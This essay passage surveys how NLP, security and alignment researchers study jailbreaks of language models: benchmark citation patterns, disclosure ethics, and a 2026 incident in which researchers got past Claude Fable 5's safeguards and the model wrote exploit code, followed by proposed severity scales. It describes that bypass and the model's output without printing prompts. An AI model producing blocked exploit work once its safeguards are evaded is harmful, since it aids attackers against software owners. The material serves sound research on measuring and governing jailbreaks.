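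The 2027 conference also won't take replication studies, which is a pity for this subject, since old jailbreaks sometimes still work on new models.

Lent and colleagues examined 80 papers on NLP security. Of these, 41 didn't discuss ethics, 36% had no usable public code, and none reported telling a developer about a flaw before publication. The lack of reported disclosure may be partly because many of the papers attacked older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves. But Lent and colleagues point out that some older models, such as Google's BERT, are still widely used, so researchers could have told the company. The searches also covered other attacks, such as backdoors, so the figures are only a rough guide to how NLP researchers treat jailbreaks.

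The available evidence doesn't show that NLP researchers care less about ethics than security researchers do. Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in only 22.3% of the papers at the four security conferences in 2024, while about half of the papers in Lent and colleagues' sample discussed ethics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all security research and the second covers only attacks on language software and defences against them. But they suggest that the fields differ mainly in what they mean by ethics. According to Lent and colleagues, NLP researchers have traditionally worried about social bias and fair pay for the people who label data, while security researchers have worried about crime.

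Security researchers generally don't ask permission to test software on their own computers, while researchers who work on minority languages increasingly seek the consent of the communities that speak them. Someone who tests jailbreaks in such a language could follow the customs of one field and offend people in the other. But waiting for consent could leave speakers of the language with a less safe model for longer.

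USENIX Security and the ACL's security workshop both hide authors' names from reviewers. USENIX still lets authors post a preprint or tell a company about a flaw during review, so anonymity need not delay a warning. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can read the reviewers' objections.

A post on a company's website or the Alignment Forum doesn't need an outside reviewer's approval, so it can appear within days of an experiment. Criticism can arrive just as quickly. For example, the comment that questioned the contrast between jailbroken and misaligned models appeared under a LessWrong post. But authors don't have to answer such comments, while they may not get a conference paper published if they ignore its reviewers.

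Informal publication also makes alignment research hard to measure. *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) mapped the themes of 410 publications listed in Scopus and Web of Science, two large academic databases that don't normally include forum posts. Counts based on these databases probably underestimate alignment researchers' contribution more than any other group's.

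### What gets a benchmark cited?

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks and 382 other papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 258 were about jailbreaks (12 benchmarks and 246 other papers).

To compare older and newer papers, they calculated each paper's citation density, the average number of citations it received per day, excluding self-citations. Of the factors they tested among the benchmarks, the h-index of the most prominent author correlated most strongly with citation density. A researcher with an h-index of 30 has written 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that h-index and citation density put the benchmarks in exactly the same order.

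The correlation could mean that people cite famous researchers because they are famous, or that famous researchers make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. The sample is also small, and 13 of the 31 benchmarks are about hallucination, so the correlation may differ for jailbreaks alone.

Benchmarks with code that ran also had a higher citation density than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but automated scores for code quality had no significant relationship with citations.

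Two doctoral researchers tried to run every benchmark, spending at most four hours setting up and fixing each one. Only 39% ran without changes, including four of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks. Repairs raised the overall share to 68%.

Repairs to benchmark code can make results harder to compare. Some benchmarks stopped working when OpenAI changed the software library that programs use to contact its models. One of the two testers rewrote the calls to the library, and the other added code to make the old calls work. Two teams can therefore report results on the same benchmark after running somewhat different programs. Chu and colleagues don't show how much this changes success rates, but it adds to the problems with judges and numbers of attempts described earlier.

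Only two of the 31 benchmarks (6%) included ethical guidance with their code. Most of the papers discussed ethics, but someone who downloads the files may never read the paper. JailbreakBench's public files contained 940 responses marked as successful jailbreaks, including phishing instructions, with no warning about how to use them. These responses came from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, so they are probably of little use to an attacker today. A warning wouldn't stop a criminal, but it might make an honest researcher more careful about sharing the files.

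Formal publication made no clear difference to how often people cited a benchmark (p = 0.072), though with only 31 papers, a real difference could easily go undetected. The result fits a field in which many people read the preprint long before the conference.

### A map of a different divide

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures a split between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller use "ethics" to mean research on matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that AI safety research is split into camps, but it doesn't measure a split among the NLP, security and alignment researchers who study jailbreaks.

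One study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. "Jailbreaking" was one of the safety keywords, so an NLP researcher and an alignment researcher who both study jailbreaks would usually both be counted as safety researchers. The 12 conferences include the main machine learning and NLP ones but not USENIX Security, CCS, IEEE S&P or NDSS, so the study misses much of the security research on jailbreaks.

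Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The share was 73.5% among safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% among ethics researchers'.

It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but there is a simple explanation. A collaboration between the camps counts against both groups' percentages but only once in the total. If x is the number of such collaborations, the two lower percentages imply about 2.77x collaborations within safety and 2.14x within ethics. The overall share is then

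(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the published figure of 83.1% exactly, but only because the calculation leaves out authors who work on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network (2,328 of 4,564). The figure therefore seems to describe collaborations among specialists, and the field as a whole is probably less divided than it suggests.

The study also found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. (The study's abstract attributes most of the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, since a few people write papers with a great many others.

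Co-authorship distances are better evidence of a divide. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. However, pairs of ethics researchers were connected slightly less often, at 15.0%.

Co-authorship also can't show whether researchers read each other's work. Two people may never write a paper together and still cite each other constantly.

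### Do the three communities cite each other?

No one appears to have published a count of how often NLP, security and alignment researchers who study jailbreaks cite one another. Chu and colleagues count a paper's citations and the number of scientific fields they came from, but don't report how many came from each of these three communities. Singh and Gupta map which subjects appear together.

Zhang's data give a partial answer for security. The 16 surveys cited 1,162 different papers on attacks or defences. Counting each paper once, however many of the surveys cited it, gives this breakdown:

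| Where the cited paper appeared | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI venues | 629 | 54% |
| Security venues | 279 | 24% |
| Preprints and other venues | 254 | 22% |

By this count, security surveys cite more than twice as many papers from AI venues as from security venues. The count is only illustrative, because it covers all of AI security, not just jailbreaks, leaves out benchmarks and earlier surveys, and doesn't measure how often AI researchers cite security papers. Surveys also try to cover a whole subject, so an ordinary security paper may cite much less from outside the field.

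NLP and security researchers draw on some of each other's jailbreak work. Xu and colleagues' security survey lists the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues and the multilingual test MultiJail, both of which NLP researchers use heavily. Xia and colleagues' survey, published at an ACL venue, describes JailbreakHub, the collection that security researchers built. These are among the best-known papers on the subject, though, and researchers may be less likely to read lesser-known papers from another field.

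Accurately counting citations between the three fields would be difficult. Shen and colleagues' study was a preprint in 2023 and a CCS paper in 2024, so citations of it can be counted under two kinds of venue. Sorting papers by author instead wouldn't help much, because some authors publish in all three fields. A count based on the usual databases would also miss most of what alignment researchers post online.

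### Who connects them?

The group at CISPA, the German research centre, is one of the clearest links. Several of its members worked on both Shen and colleagues' study, which appeared at CCS, and *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. In 2025 the group also published JailbreakRadar, a comparison of jailbreak attacks, at ACL and another jailbreak paper at NeurIPS, so its work has appeared in all three kinds of venue. Methods can still differ, though. JailbreakRadar's judge counted far more successes than Huang and colleagues did in their own labelling.

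The ACL has tried to connect NLP and security research more permanently through a special interest group on security, SIGSEC. Researchers proposed the group in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, according to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025). In its announcement, SIGSEC says it wants to "bridge the Information Security and Computational Linguistics communities" and that security researchers were already working on that link. The group runs the workshop, talks and a mailing list.

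The LLMSEC workshop took place alongside the ACL's annual meeting in Vienna in August 2025. It followed the ACL's rules on anonymity and format but borrowed the "war story", an account of a real investigation or operation, from security conferences. A war story doesn't need new statistics as long as other people can learn from it. This lets people who defend products tell academics what they see, even if they have no time to run a formal study.

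The workshop is still small. The ACL's online archive lists 16 papers under its *Special Interest Group for Security*, all from 2025. The workshop also depends on a few people. Derczynski, one of its organisers and SIGSEC's president, wrote the survey of NLP security with Lent, and two of their co-authors, Bjerva and Galinkin, were keynote speakers. If they moved on to other work, the ACL would keep its interest group but might lose some of its best contacts in security.

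SaTML is a small conference that brings together security and machine learning researchers. Roytburg and Miller's data include 130 SaTML papers, compared with 15,407 from NeurIPS. They class SaTML as an ethics and safety venue, while Zhang treats it as a security venue.

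## What happened when a government had to judge a jailbreak?

In June 2026 the US government decided within days that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 mattered, a judgment that can take conference reviewers months. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models worldwide. People mostly agreed about what the jailbroken model had done but disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, and only its safeguards kept the public from using the same hacking abilities.

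A hobbyist claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic rejected the claim. A report by Amazon researchers had far more effect. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

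On Friday, June 12, the Department of Commerce put both models under export controls, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS.

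Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected US organisations, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and attackers may find variations that work better, as researchers did after OpenAI's 2023 fix for old jailbreaks.

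### Three tests of the same behaviour

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to perform a task that its safeguards were supposed to block. If that is enough to count as a jailbreak, they had found one. Anthropic didn't really deny this, since it called the technique a bypass and trained a classifier to stop it.

Anthropic preferred to judge the jailbreak by what an attacker would gain from it. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later named Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 among the weaker models that had this ability. It also asked eight other models to show how to exploit the one vulnerability for which Fable 5 had written code, and all eight could.

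Katie Moussouris, a security researcher known for her work on vulnerability disclosure, argued that the model was doing ordinary defensive work, since programmers have to find flaws before they can fix them.

Anthropic's test and Moussouris's both suggest that Amazon's finding was not serious, but they would disagree about other cases:

| What a jailbroken model does | Blocked task performed? | More than weaker models can do? | More than ordinary defence? |
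|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws that weaker models also find | Yes | No | No |
| Finds a flaw no other model can, for the software's owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes ransomware that weaker models could also write | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic doesn't apply its own test to everything. In a later post listing what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, it prohibits ransomware regardless of what other models can do. It allows some searching for vulnerabilities, but tries to stop users from finding any that other widely available models can't easily find, even though defenders would like to know about those too.

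The same list makes part of Amazon's finding harder to dismiss. It classes writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", meaning work that security professionals do but that could also cause serious harm, and Anthropic intends to block it. Anthropic had said the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work, yet one of the outputs was code demonstrating an exploit. Defenders do write such code to prove that a flaw is real, but Anthropic seems to have had better reasons than general caution for wanting to block it.

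Anthropic's comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. If weaker models can find the same ones, an attacker would gain little from those answers. But the technique might also have worked on more difficult software, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Security researchers usually demonstrate a flaw with a small example, so a modest demonstration is weak evidence that the flaw is modest. Anthropic may be right to conclude that the technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos model, but the comparison with weaker models can't establish that alone.

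### Why did the government act?

The government has published little of its reasoning. According to Anthropic, the order cited national security but gave no details, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. CNAS quotes the administration as calling the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". It also writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Officials therefore seem to have considered who reported the jailbreak and how the company responded, as well as what the model did.

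Officials had a reasonable case for moving quickly, since access to a model is easy to restore. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and a technique that got past its safeguards might have given anyone the hacking skills of Mythos 5. If officials had waited for a full investigation and the technique had turned out to be serious, attackers could have used it in the meantime.

The order is harder to defend. It covered Mythos 5, whose few approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was little reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. It also restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost access to the model.

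Anthropic objected that a narrow, potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new releases of the most advanced models. The argument is strong because the UK's AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Anthropic does support letting the government block unsafe releases, under a law with transparent procedures and technical standards.

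Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in the outcome, because it needed its newest models back on sale. It ran the comparison with weaker models itself, then proposed a severity scale that would give a finding like Amazon's the lowest level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies tend to dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is. None of this makes Anthropic's results wrong, and anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the comparison because Anthropic named the models it tested.

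The best support from outside Anthropic came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the same department that issued the order. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That secondhand assessment concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't establish how serious Amazon's finding was.

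### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by what they unblock. The sorting depends on the "safety margin" described in the first section, which consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block out of caution.

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one, but not to anything clearly harmful.
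- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity because they limit what an attacker can do.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. It said that nobody had found a universal one, although testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours trying before the release. But CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. The two accounts are compatible, because a jailbreak can work on long tasks without being universal, but the Institute's result makes Anthropic's statement less reassuring.

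Anthropic and CNAS also use "universal" differently. In Anthropic's statement, it describes a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. CNAS uses it for a jailbreak that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and gives the example of DAN, which worked on questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content. On CNAS's scale, a jailbreak that unlocked all of a model's hacking skills and nothing else would rank below one that also worked in other fields.

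The three categories combine how harmful the unblocked behaviour is with how much of it there is. A technique that unblocked everything in the safety margin but nothing dangerous would be broad but minor. If another technique produced a single attack on software that half the world's banks use, "narrow" would be accurate but would badly understate the danger. Anthropic's severity scale partly solves this problem by scoring harm and breadth separately.

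### How the severity scale works

Anthropic started drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Companies didn't know which reports to deal with first, and governments didn't know when to intervene. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

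An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** (G) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other public models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
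- **Breadth** (B) is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** (E) is how little work and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that takes many attempts scores lower than one that works on the first try, so this is where the attack success rate matters most.
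- **Discoverability** (D) is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets full marks if it is already public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. There is one exception:

If G = 0, the level is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total is G + B + E + D.

Assessors can raise the level given by the formula if they think it underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because one particular output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses.

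The exception for zero gain has a large effect. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a jailbreak that scores 1 for gain and 4 on everything else totals 13 out of 16. If the assessor changes the gain to 0, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even though it is just as broad, easy to use and widely known. The hardest judgement on the scale may therefore be whether a gain is very small or zero, which was also the main disagreement about Fable 5. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0, but an assessor who suspected a small gain would have to score the other three axes too.

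Adding the axes together can also produce odd rankings. A secret technique that scores 4 for gain and 0 on everything else totals 4, far below the 13 for a widely known one that helps attackers slightly. This makes some sense as a measure of immediate risk, since nobody can misuse a technique they don't have. But the technique could leak, and its discoverability score would then rise quickly. A jailbreak also scores lower if a researcher reports it privately than if they post it online, which would be an unfortunate incentive if companies used the scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or how much to pay for reports.

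### One flaw at two dates

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that records what a program does. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. Anthropic uses it to show how capability gain changes over time.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to discover Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak helps the attacker a great deal. In a third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous and every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing and the level is CJS-0.

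With numbers chosen only for illustration, the technique might score 8 in 2021: 4 for gain, 0 for breadth if it works only on this flaw, 3 for ease and 1 for discoverability. An assessor could then raise the level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for doing so. By the present day the technique may be all over the internet, which would raise its discoverability to 4, but the scoring stops because the gain is now 0.

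The rule seems right for deciding what to work on this week, because a company shouldn't hurry to stop its model from repeating what any scanner can report. But it means a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because another company releases a more capable model.

It is unclear whether another company's poorly protected model should count as an available tool. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If jailbroken versions of the weaker pair count towards the baseline, a jailbreak of Fable 5 looks less serious because its competitors are easy to break. Every company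 could then call its own jailbreaks minor while attackers had plenty of help available. If they don't count, the scale ignores tools that a determined attacker can buy for a few hundred dollars. (The test took place after Anthropic added the new classifier, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would have done in June.)

### Comparison with scores for software flaws

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its main score depends on how an attack works, such as whether the attacker can launch it over the internet and whether they need a password first, and on how much damage it does to the system. CVSS sorts the scores into bands called None, Low, Medium, High and Critical, the same names Anthropic uses.

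Unlike the main CVSS score, a CJS level depends on the date of the assessment. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the main score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when scanners can detect the flaw or most people have installed the patch. A CJS level describes what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's resources at a particular moment, so it needs a date. Two companies that assess the same jailbreak six months apart could correctly give it different levels.

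Security teams have learned not to rely on CVSS alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a series of questions to decide, for example, whether to fix a flaw immediately or in the next scheduled update.

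EPSS and SSVC would each fill a gap in Anthropic's draft. None of the draft's four axes measures whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, which EPSS tries to predict for software. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were actively using to devastate power grids or banks. An assessor would have to account for active use by raising the level afterwards. SSVC's approach might have helped in June, because Anthropic had to decide how to change a classifier and the government had to decide whether to restrict a product, and agreeing on a number would not have settled either decision.

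Jailbreaks are also harder to tell apart than software flaws. A software flaw is usually in a particular piece of code, and a patch removes it. But it is often unclear whether a reworded jailbreak prompt is the same technique or a new one. An assessor who counts variations as part of the technique will therefore give it a higher score for breadth than one who defines it narrowly.

### Whose view of jailbreaks does the scale adopt?

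Most of the scale comes from security research. It measures how much effort a jailbreak saves an attacker who has certain tools and skills. But security researchers commonly treat any bypass of a safeguard as a vulnerability, and the scale does not. The fluent but useless answer to a disguised request gives the attacker no added capability, so the scoring stops at CJS-0. A security researcher might still record the bypass, and would want to try the same disguise on questions the model can answer well. An assessor who scores only the one answer may miss a serious technique because someone demonstrated it on a question the model answers badly.

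An NLP researcher couldn't learn from a CJS level which feature of the wording worked or whether the same request would succeed in Yoruba, and an alignment researcher couldn't learn what safety training failed to teach. The cause of a jailbreak affects its level only indirectly, since assessors may raise the level when the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Two jailbreaks could therefore have the same level even though one reveals a gap in a single classifier and the other reveals a weakness that the next model will also have.

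The draft covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic excludes cheating in games, fraud without hacking, and most financial crime from the classifiers the draft accompanies, though it blocks some of these in other ways. Anthropic also doesn't consider revealing Claude's system prompt a security risk, and it publishes such prompts.

The same axes might not work well for other harms. Jailbreaks that help experts get the top score for capability gain, which makes sense if the most dangerous hackers are already skilled. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic designed its earlier tests around an untrained person who needs help at every step, so a jailbreak that helps only beginners could be very serious. The axes fit hate speech even less well, because plenty of it is already available, and a jailbreak that produces more may score zero for capability gain while still hurting the people targeted.

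### Rival scales and a wider proposal

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own proposal to judge jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" is close to capability gain, because content that is already available ranks low. "Diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. "Depth", which has no equivalent in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that keeps working through a long conversation or while the model carries out a task as an agent. This is a useful addition because an attack on a computer network usually takes many steps.

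CNAS would also have the government judge jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from other companies and assess the risk. They would then match the response to the risk, from a simple patch to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. This would answer the objection that companies grade their own failures. But government assessors would need enough staff and computing power to test quickly, and their judgement could be political too.

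Another existing score almost reverses Anthropic's priorities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI models, uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects the technique works on, and F the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95.

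This formula doesn't measure what an attacker gains. A trick that made every model give faithful answers that are available in any library would score 10, and Anthropic would rate it CJS-0. 0DIN also sets R to zero if a technique can't be adapted to other subjects, so a jailbreak that works on only one subject and only one of the ten models would score 3.65 even with perfect fidelity. If that model were the best in the world at hacking, Anthropic's scale could rate the jailbreak much higher. 0DIN's score is better for finding weaknesses shared across the industry, which Anthropic's four axes don't measure.

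Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on the scale. The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notice of significant jailbreaks, and new safeguards to test independently. It also said a team would watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Officials should therefore hear from Anthropic sooner about the next serious jailbreak, though they could still disagree with the company about its severity.

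By November the idea of a shared scale had spread beyond Anthropic and its first partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its backing makes competing companies more likely to describe jailbreaks in the same terms, but it doesn't provide an independent assessor. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted either proposal as its test for restricting a model.
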